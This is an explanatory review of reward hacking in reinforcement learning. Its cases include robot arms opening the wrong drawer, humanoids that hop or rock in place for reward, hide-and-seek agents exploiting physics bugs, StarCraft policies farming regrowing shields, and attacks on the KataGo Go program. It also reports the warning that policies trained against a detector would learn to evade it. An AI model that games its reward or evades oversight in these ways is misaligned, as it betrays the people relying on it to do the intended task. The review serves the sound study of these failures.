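The shortcut survived the move to hardware because it didn't depend on errors in the simulated physics, and a real arm can pull the wrong drawer as easily as a simulated one. The 14-point difference between Robometer and the true measurement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, but all three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on the true measurement.

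The last row shows their fix. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it started, redrew the images and scored them with Robometer. In the new images, an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer failures without reducing success. The method needs a simulator, so it can't correct a policy that learns directly on a real robot.

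Luo and colleagues tried a simpler fix, setting the reward to zero whenever an unmentioned object moved. It did not work because opening the middle drawer often nudged the others, so successful attempts lost their reward too.

They also propose a test to run before training. Engineers record a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures and check whether the reward model scores those failures above the attempts they could replace. In nine simulated studies, the test correctly predicted whether these failures would increase, and seven of the predictions came before training. The test only covers the kinds of failure that engineers label, so they must already have wrong objects in mind.

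### Faults that take longer than the test

The wrong-drawer fault showed up in the Franka trials because it occurred in almost a quarter of attempts, but rare faults are much harder to find. If a robot completes 120 attempts without a particular fault, the fault could still occur in up to 2.5 per cent of attempts, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Contact with people can be rarer still. If someone bumps into a robot once in 500 hours of operation, and the policy reacts dangerously one time in 20, there will be one dangerous reaction every 10,000 hours on average. Boston Dynamics' internal fleet runs for 2,000 hours a week, so it would have one about every five weeks, but only if staff bump into the robots as often, and in the same ways, as the public would.

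Wear depends on how many hours each machine has run, so it appears no sooner in a large fleet than in a small one. If 100 robots share those 2,000 hours equally, each runs for 20 hours a week. A gait that ruins a gearbox after 1,000 hours would take 50 weeks to do so, and by then the fleet would have run for 100,000 hours. Spot's training runs last at most 20 seconds, so only the penalties on torque and jerky commands train the policy to limit gearbox wear. Those penalties are based on the designers' estimate of what causes wear, and if the estimate is wrong, the designers may not find out until the gearboxes begin to fail.

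## Does repeated revision of the reward arrive at the intended behaviour?

Designers seldom choose the right penalties at the first attempt, so they train a policy on the reward, look at what the policy does, revise the reward and repeat. This process is called iterative reward design. The highway team went through four versions of its reward before the simulated cars kept sensible gaps. The final behaviour depends on how well a person or program judges each policy.

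### Tuning by hand

All eight driving-research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or replaced terms until training produced a policy they were happy with.

Trial and error does catch some shortcuts, because behaviour such as a car driving in circles is easy to notice. Knox and colleagues think trial and error is probably why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained driving policies.

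A designer who stops revising once one combination of reward, training algorithm and training time gives a good result may miss shortcuts that appear when the algorithm or training time changes. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than they trained the trial versions. If a shortcut takes long training to discover, it will appear only after the designer has stopped revising. A stronger algorithm can also find shortcuts that the trial versions missed, as it did in NetHack.

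Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune shaping rewards, provided they stay separate from the true objective, and may also change the objective after learning something about the task. For example, someone who sees a car throw its passengers about may realise that comfort should count and add a term for it.

### A reward that works in one layout

A reward is overfitted if it works only under the conditions in which the designer tested it. Booth, Knox and colleagues examined this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that people experienced in reinforcement learning struggled to write a good reward even for a very small game called Hungry-Thirsty.

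*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes the game. A software agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

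The obvious way to write the reward is to score each condition by how good it is. Suppose the designer gives 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry only, and 0 for being both. That ranking is uncontroversial. For simplicity, assume that a drink prevents thirst for exactly ten steps. The agent can then make regular trips to the food, or stay at the water, drink constantly and never eat.

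| Distance from water to food | Steps fed, per trip | Steps hungry only | Steps hungry and thirsty | Average reward for making trips | Average reward for staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 6 steps | 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

With the food in a nearby corner, making trips scores higher and the agent learns to feed itself. With the food in the opposite corner, the agent does better by standing at the water and going hungry for ever. A designer who tested only the first layout would have no reason to revise the reward. (Lowering the 0.5 to anything below 0.4 would make trips the better choice in both layouts.)

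The behaviour a reward favours also depends on the training settings. In the second layout, a discount factor of 0.99 still favours staying at the water. With a discount factor of 0.9, making trips scores slightly higher, because the agent eats before it has to walk back thirsty and the later discomfort counts for less. So a designer could tune the reward using a discount factor of 0.9, pass it to a colleague who uses 0.99, and the colleague's agent would never eat, even though nobody had changed the reward.

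The mistake was to score each condition separately, even though training adds the scores up over time. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, but half a point per step adds up to enough reward that the agent stays in that condition.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues automated the loop with Eureka, which they presented in 2024 and which many later systems build on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how it works:

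1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It writes a batch of reward functions as Python programs.
2. A computer trains a separate policy on each reward.
3. It measures how well each policy does the task and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward, the policy's score and a summary of how each term changed during training. It then writes a new batch.

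In one run, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. Eureka's first batch contained eight working reward programs. The best produced a policy that pressed the button 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. The language model then revised the best reward, which had terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it.

Formally, the loop looks for

the reward R that maximises F(the policy trained on R)

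where F is a separate score for judging policies. In 2009, Singh and colleagues used the word fitness for F, to distinguish what the designer cares about from what the policy learns to maximise. The separation is useful because a reward can contain any number of hints without changing F. If a policy collects the hints and never presses the button, its reward is high but F is zero, and Eureka drops that reward.

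However, the loop is also an optimiser, and it maximises F. If F scores a shortcut highly, the loop will favour rewards that teach it. Eureka uses the benchmark's own measure of success as F. REvolve, a later system, can use people's choices between pairs of videos. RDA uses a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to rate how far the robot completed the task from still frames.

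### What further rounds add

It was hard to tell which of these systems worked best, because each team had tested its own with different tasks, language models and training algorithms. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh therefore built a common benchmark, BIRD, and rewrote 14 published methods to run in it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks, which include moving objects with a robot arm, controlling simple walkers, caring for a patient and making a humanoid walk or crawl.

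One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward. Most methods had five rounds of eight rewards, so each search trained 40 policies. REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA was ahead. The researchers found no consistent difference in performance among the other methods.

They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in the methods to which it applied. Only four clearly helped:

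- ranking the rewards by task success
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- letting the language model see its last four turns
- using the version of each policy that had earned the most reward during training, even if it wasn't the last version

Most of the other choices, including many of the team's own ideas, had small or uncertain effects. This makes it harder to trust a designer's intuition about how to improve the loop, although the team tested only a small part of the more than 300 settings in BIRD.

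Later rounds brought smaller gains than early ones. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the weights once it has chosen the terms. If the terms leave out how hard a robot presses, changing their weights will not add it.

In a separate test on the ten robot-arm tasks, the team let Eureka try 80 rewards in total. Ten rounds of eight produced about the same average success as a single round of 80, in which the language model got no feedback. The single round worked because some of the 80 rewards were good and the computer could pick them out. Feedback mattered more when Eureka could try only 16 rewards, and one round of 16 did worse than several smaller rounds on three of the harder tasks.

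The researchers also checked whether the rewards were moving towards the reference reward, which came with each benchmark and was hidden from the language model. Their distance measure is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 when the rewards are unrelated. It ignores differences that come only from potential-based shaping. They ran four methods on each of the ten arm tasks. Between the first round and the last, the distance to the reference reward fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

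That isn't a failure in itself, because rewards closer to the reference did not generally train better policies. There are evidently many ways to write a reward that works. But the result does show that successive revisions don't necessarily bring the designer nearer to a single correct formula.

### Hopping backwards for a high score

The scores so far came from the benchmarks. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to see whether those scores matched what people wanted. They rated how completely the robot had done the task and, for most of the clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows the task completion ratings, with both scales running from 0 to 1.

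| Simulated tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple walkers and similar | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient care | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The benchmark scores and the raters' scores agreed well for the robot arm, where a viewer can see whether a drawer is open. For the humanoid, the benchmark scores were far more favourable than the ratings. Of the 67 learned humanoid policies in the study, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but all nine made the robot flail, and the raters judged them unnatural.

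The fault was in the reference reward rather than in training, which often finds odd movements. To check this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The reference reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

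On the patient-care tasks, by contrast, the raters' judgements were more favourable than the benchmark scores, because the camera was often too far away for the raters to see whether the robot's tool was touching the patient. Judges of the simulated grasping hand had made much the same mistake.

One of these robots learned to scratch an itch and earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which the researchers note is enough to cause severe pain. The robot also scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which represents the patient's preferences. That score was enough to reject the policy, but the loop didn't use it.

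An unnatural movement isn't always a shortcut. A robot that moves at the right speed with an ugly gait has arguably done what the designer asked. It is harder to argue that a robot rocking in place is walking, or that one crushing an arm is scratching it. The raters scored 75 clips highly for completion, and 11 of those looked unnatural.

Both raters had worked on the study and knew its purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion, except on the humanoid clips, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The team chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportions don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

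The clips also revealed a problem with using a vision-language model as the judge. On the policies with the highest benchmark scores, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A loop that relies on such a judge gets less useful feedback as its policies improve. The model had also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and the team could produce better clips only after a person noticed this.

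The researchers hypothesise that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness.

### Scissors held slightly open

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model writes a reward that a policy can game, using 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. It found that 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards led policies to earn high reward while failing the task, compared with 4.7 per cent for URDP, a newer system that also tunes the weights of each reward. Another 21.2 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 12.6 per cent of URDP's gave the policy too little guidance to learn anything.

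In one task the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The policy learned to hold them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without finishing the task.

These percentages cover all the rewards that the systems proposed, including those they later discarded. Eureka wrote 16 rewards per round in this study. If each had a 10.4 per cent chance of being gamed, about 83 per cent of rounds would contain at least one gamed reward. Eureka then compares the policies by actual success and would normally discard the one that holds the scissors slightly open. It can do this because the simulator measures how far the scissors have opened. If a fallible judge had to assess success from camera images instead, Eureka could select a gamed reward.

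Yang and colleagues propose keeping bad terms out of the reward from the start. They collected about 140 reward functions that Eureka and URDP had written for 14 of the tasks. For each function, they tried 30 sets of weights, trained a policy on each set and recorded how well it did. From these results and recordings of the movements, they estimated a graph of which quantities affect success and which only correlate with it. When the language model writes a reward for a new task, they give it this graph and tell it to assign no weight to any term without a path to success in the graph.

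With the graph, the language model wrote rewards for the other six tasks without revision, and the resulting policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time on average. When the model had to guess the graph from the task description, average success fell to 9 per cent. The instruction to leave out irrelevant terms was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the evidence in the graph.

That evidence took 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. One round of revision takes about an hour on the same processors, and Eureka used four rounds per task, so the graph starts to save time after about 13 new tasks. The method still depends on trial and error, but the trials happen once, in advance. The graph also covers only the quantities that went into it. Yang and colleagues give liquids and soft objects as examples of things it can't handle.

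The count of gamed rewards covers only Eureka and URDP, so it doesn't measure how much the graph reduces gaming. Yang and colleagues did test their rewards on recordings from a real robot, which a person had steered to 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. When they paired each success with each failure, their rewards scored the success higher in 96.5 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 53.9 per cent for rewards written without the graph.

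However, the robot never ran a policy trained on these rewards, and the failures came from a person who was not trying to get a high reward. In the drawer experiment, a robot trained with a reward model that did well on a similar test still learned to open the wrong drawer.

### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

Every method so far has to train policies to find out whether a reward is good. Comparing the reward with human judgement first, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car and the crash, takes less computation. The comparisons have to be difficult enough that a bad reward could fail them. While developing new methods, the BIRD team tried an automatic check that each reward scored an expert's recorded movements above those of a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, and the team dropped it.

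Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded runs from best to worst. The reward function ranks the same runs by their return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If there are no ties, it is simply the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

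In their example, a car earns 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The person also considers a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

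The coefficient weighs every pair equally, even though the one disagreement here matters most. It can also reach 1 while the reward is still flawed. If the reward deducts 100 points for a crash, the gamble is worth −1 and the rankings agree completely. But that reward would still score a car that crashes on one trip in 12 higher than one that stays parked. This flaw would show up only if the person also ranked a gamble with a smaller risk.

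Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the runs start the same way, so a designer can add hints of that form without rechecking the ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants saw a ranking of 12 runs of the Hungry-Thirsty game, then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. The researchers determined which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and a range of settings, so that the answer would not depend on a single algorithm or setting. Participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and just over half did no better than guessing. They were right 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the rankings.

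This was a favourable test. The ranking was supposed to come from an expert, but the researchers generated it from the game's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. The participants also only had to choose between finished rewards.

### From choosing a reward to writing one

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners themselves set the weights for the eight terms of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. They also received 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each pair. Every time they changed the weights, they saw the new return for each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

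The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward. Policies from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is very uncertain because there were so few people. In the group without the coefficient, the standard error was also 20 percentage points. With five people, this means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards hardly ever worked. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled.

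The coefficient did not save much work. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, and the others 50 times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried leaving out the manual tuning and having a computer learn a reward that agrees with the expert's choices. The coefficient moves in jumps as pairs change order, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC. For each pair of clips, the training loss is

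1 − tanh(α × (return of the preferred clip − return of the other clip))

where α controls how steep the curve is. This loss can never exceed 2. The usual loss, based on the preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used, has no upper limit. If the reward puts the wrong clip 10 points ahead, the usual loss is about 10, and at 100 points it is about 100. One mislabelled pair can therefore pull the usual method a long way off course, while its influence on Soft-TAC is limited.

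On three simulated control tasks, rewards learned with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than those learned with the usual loss. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that in the limit of a very steep curve, mistakes in the labels don't change which reward is best, as long as the labeller gets each kind of comparison right more than half the time. The proof covers carelessness and close calls, but not a labeller who is misled by the camera angle in the same way every time, because most of their labels for those clips would be wrong.

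## When one shortcut is closed, does another appear?

After a patch, further training may produce the intended behaviour or a different shortcut, and researchers have described both outcomes. A second shortcut may have been available all along, and the system might have found it even without the patch, given longer training or a larger network.

### Hiders who ran away

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The players could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each step the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite score. The hiders had a head start of 96 of the game's 240 steps.

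In early versions, the playground had no edges. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty of 10 points for leaving an 18-metre square. The teams then developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for, but other behaviour followed.

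| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the playground |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes and over the shelter walls |

Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could grab it and push, and the box moved with the seeker on top. The hiders also found a physics fault. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers couldn't use it.

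The ramp trick depended on the patch, since there had been no outer walls to push a ramp through before it, although hiders in an open playground could have carried the ramps away. Box riding was possible without the patch because it relied on a rule about how players moved. It took roughly three times as long to emerge in training as ramp locking did. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last new strategy, and if they had stopped there, they would have had no sign that the seekers could ride boxes.

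Accounts differ on how serious the original shortcut was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win by running away. Packt Hub, a trade-press site, reported in a summary of the project that this happened only in rare cases when there was no penalty. If running away always worked, the seekers could hardly have learned anything until the researchers stopped it, so training reached the later exploits only because of the patch. If it was rare, training might have reached them anyway.

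The hiders eventually learned, without an engineer's patch, to counter box riding by locking every box before they built a shelter. This defence was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote afterwards that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

### Two shortcuts in StarCraft, in an uncertain order

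The designers of the StarCraft benchmark had to stop units from leaving the zone where the learned policies controlled them, but the benchmark also had another shortcut. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), policies are by default rewarded for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning the battle. Some enemies have shields that regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover and then attack them again.

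Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing it outright earns 150 for damage. Stripping the shield, waiting for it to regrow and stripping it again earns another 50 each time, limited only by the length of the battle. As with the circling bicycle, the reward counts progress but has no penalty for going back. Subtracting 1 for every shield point that regrows would reduce the net reward for each cycle to roughly zero.

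Dharna and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of which shortcut came first. In one, the units started leaving the zone after the designers dealt with the shields, which would be an example of one shortcut replacing another. The other comes from Jakob Foerster, whom they quote as remembering the units leaving in "the first experiments", which used no reward shaping. The shield shortcut needs shaping, because a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing gives no reward for damage. Foerster's account therefore suggests that the units left the zone first, and that the shield shortcut appeared later, after a reward for damage was added to help the policies learn. In that case, the second shortcut came from the added reward and not from fixing the boundary. The two accounts can't both be right unless the team turned shaping off again for a while, so the case is weak evidence about whether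 closing one shortcut leads to another.

The shield shortcut also persisted despite whatever the designers did about it. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), published two years after the benchmark, describes a policy that controlled three long-range units against five shielded enemies. After a short period of training, the policy won almost every battle. With more training, its average reward rose quickly while its win rate fell, apparently because it had learned to keep the enemies alive. Stopping training early would have preserved a good policy, but anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the later policy was better.

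### A threshold that was too low

Whidden's attempt to train a policy to play the video game Pokémon Red is a simpler case. Rewards in this game are far apart, so he added one for seeing something new. The program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with them. If none was similar enough, the policy earned a reward and the program added the new screen to the collection.

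The policy left the first room, went outside and stayed in one part of the starting town. The water, flowers and people there moved in random combinations, which kept producing screens that counted as new and earned rewards. Whidden then raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. This stopped the animations from earning repeated rewards, and the policy went on to explore the rest of the map.

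This patch worked because the program already measured how much of the screen changed. A flower changes a small part of the screen and a new town changes nearly all of it, so a single threshold could separate the distraction from the exploration Whidden wanted. The fix would have been harder if the distraction had changed the screen as much as a new town does, as a television showing random pictures across the whole view would. Whidden's account covers only this reward, and a policy that explores the map hasn't necessarily learned to play the game.

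### Which patches become stories

Two earlier cases also had opposite outcomes. Circuits that picked up radio waves appeared after the rule against mains hum was introduced, but no further reward hacking was found after the simulated factory worker was given a new reward. Counting such cases would not reliably show how often patches fail, because the count would depend mostly on which cases people write about.

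Suppose engineers make 1,000 patches, and another shortcut follows 100 of them. Researchers write up one in four of those 100, because they make good stories, but only one in 100 of the other 900. That gives 25 reports of a second shortcut and 9 of a patch that worked. A reader of these reports would conclude that about three-quarters of patches lead to another shortcut, when only one in ten does.

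Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, but some are more useful than others for estimating how often a new shortcut appears after a fix. The flowers alone make the Pokémon case surprising, so it would probably have been included whatever happened after the patch. Hide-and-seek is a poor basis for the estimate because it is famous partly for one exploit following another.

Fixes that work can also go unnoticed, like the height limit that kept the simulated humanoid from sliding on its hips, so reported cases can overstate how often a second shortcut appears. They can also understate it, because some second shortcuts are never detected and a company may prefer not to publish those it finds.

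Anecdotes can show that a second shortcut sometimes appears and how it does. To learn what makes it more likely, researchers have to set the conditions in advance and report every result.

### Larger networks under the same reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the strength of the optimiser in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each environment, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for it. They trained policies on a proxy and graded them on the true reward. In the main experiments, they varied the size of the policy's network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

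| Environment | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
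| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward was for short commuting times, and the proxy was for high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

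A car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy, by stopping on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 28 and the average over all 21 is 26.7, but its passengers don't reach their destination.

In these experiments, Pan and colleagues kept the proxy the same and made the optimiser stronger, without patching anything. Their result is relevant to patches because engineers have to judge a patched reward by the policies they can train at the time. A reward for average speed would have passed a test with a small network, and results from several small networks would have given little warning of what a larger one would do.

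Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In one traffic experiment, rounding the policy's acceleration commands to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then declined. In the epidemic experiment, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

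Not all five failures are shortcuts in the ordinary sense, and some are much easier to defend than the cars that refuse to merge. In the epidemic, policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse on the true reward because it also penalised the political damage from restricting people before there were obvious signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk. This counted as a failure because the true reward was based on the patient's costs, including insulin and hospital visits, though plenty of patients would prefer the lower risk.

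The failure rate of five out of nine isn't an estimate for ordinary rewards, because Pan and colleagues wrote every proxy to be wrong in some way. Even so, in most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across a policy's runs, and the correlation was negative only for the merging cars rewarded for average speed. A designer who checked that the two scores tended to rise together would have approved several of the rewards that later failed. A reward that agrees well with a person's rankings of recorded runs could also fail later, if a stronger policy behaves unlike anything in the recordings.

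### When a better policy ignores the shortcut

More capable training doesn't always make matters worse. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, policies with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true score went up as well. (Some policies did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while time went on, which let them survive without shooting or flying.)

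Dharna and colleagues describe a similar software-only case in the video game Minecraft. Researchers at OpenAI started with a policy that imitated videos of people playing and trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. The policy found a glitch in the game's recipe book that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The reward program counted the item, but the policy couldn't use it. Without a working crafting table, it couldn't make a pickaxe, so it never reached the later, larger rewards.

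A policy that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games did not use this glitch. People nearly always craft basic tools in those minutes, so the policy was already good at crafting them properly. The researchers think this skill protected it, because once a policy can regularly use real tools to get larger rewards, using the glitch loses more reward than it gains.

These results suggest that the effect of a stronger optimiser depends on whether the shortcut or the real task scores higher. In Minecraft the real task scored higher, but the policy needed enough skill to do it. On the ramp, stopping scored higher than merging, and a weak policy merged only because it hadn't discovered stopping. A designer who patches a reward can use this as a rough test: better training should help if doing the task properly would clearly score higher than any remaining shortcut. The test is difficult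 to apply because the designer has to know what the remaining shortcuts would score.

### Trying to catch the change automatically

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could flag a bad policy without access to the true reward. The software compared how the unknown policy and a trusted one, usually with a small or medium-sized network, would act in the same situations. A large difference was supposed to indicate a bad policy.

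Three detectors were scored on how often they rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Across five tasks, their scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and none was best on all of them. Even a detector that works well may flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better.

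Engineers might go further and penalise whatever the detector flags. Pan and colleagues warn that training would then search for policies that evade the detector, so the detector would have to withstand that search. Experiments on Go programs tested a similar contest, in which one side adds defences and the other looks for ways round them.

### Patching a Go program

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it. One of the researchers learned to beat KataGo the same way without the program's help.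 People can easily tell novices how to avoid the trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could look up how the program would respond to any position but couldn't see its weights.

For the first defence, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from hand-written positions that contained the ring trap. This began in December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players reported other versions of the trap. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the program to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved program. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in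 case the usual type was causing the blind spot.

The defended program is generally harder to beat when it searches more, which roughly means considering more positions before each move.

| Defended program | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, example positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
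| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, with positions from the two attacks above | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
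| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After training on the example positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the patched program, and its win rate rose from 0 to as high as 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

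In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It expected to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The attacker used the delay to rescue stones that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with this rule and received a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024 its developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training games, but Tseng and colleagues produced another successful ring attack against the retrained version.

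The nine rounds improved the program's protection, but not enough. The program learned to beat each attacker in more than 95 per cent of games, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the final attacker still won 90 per cent of games in one test, and 42 per cent when the program searched most deeply. The separate attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program. It easily beat a program that searched 512 positions but hardly ever beat one that searched 4,096, so the defence made at least this attack much less useful.

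Most of the attacks that worked reliably were of the same type. They differed in the ring's position, its size and the stones inside it, but a person finds them all about equally easy to avoid. The defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured. An engineer's list of known faults has a similar weakness if retraining removes the listed examples but not close variants of them.

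Tseng and colleagues see some grounds for hope. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing as learning the defences. If researchers could find varied attacks with less computing, a program might train on enough of them to leave none that work. They also suggest training methods that don't rely on a program playing only against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exposes it.

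### Why a robot is not a Go program

These experiments are only an analogy for reward design, because a Go program faces an opponent trained to beat it and most robots face no such opponent. The closest match to the attacker is the robot's own training. Both search for a high score while their target, the Go program or the reward function, stays fixed.

The attacker, however, can't beat KataGo by playing better Go, so training favours any exploit that wins. A robot can often score well by doing its intended task, as the grasping hand would if no remaining shortcut scored higher. The Go experiments don't include this option, so their win rates probably overstate how often patching a reward would lead to another shortcut.

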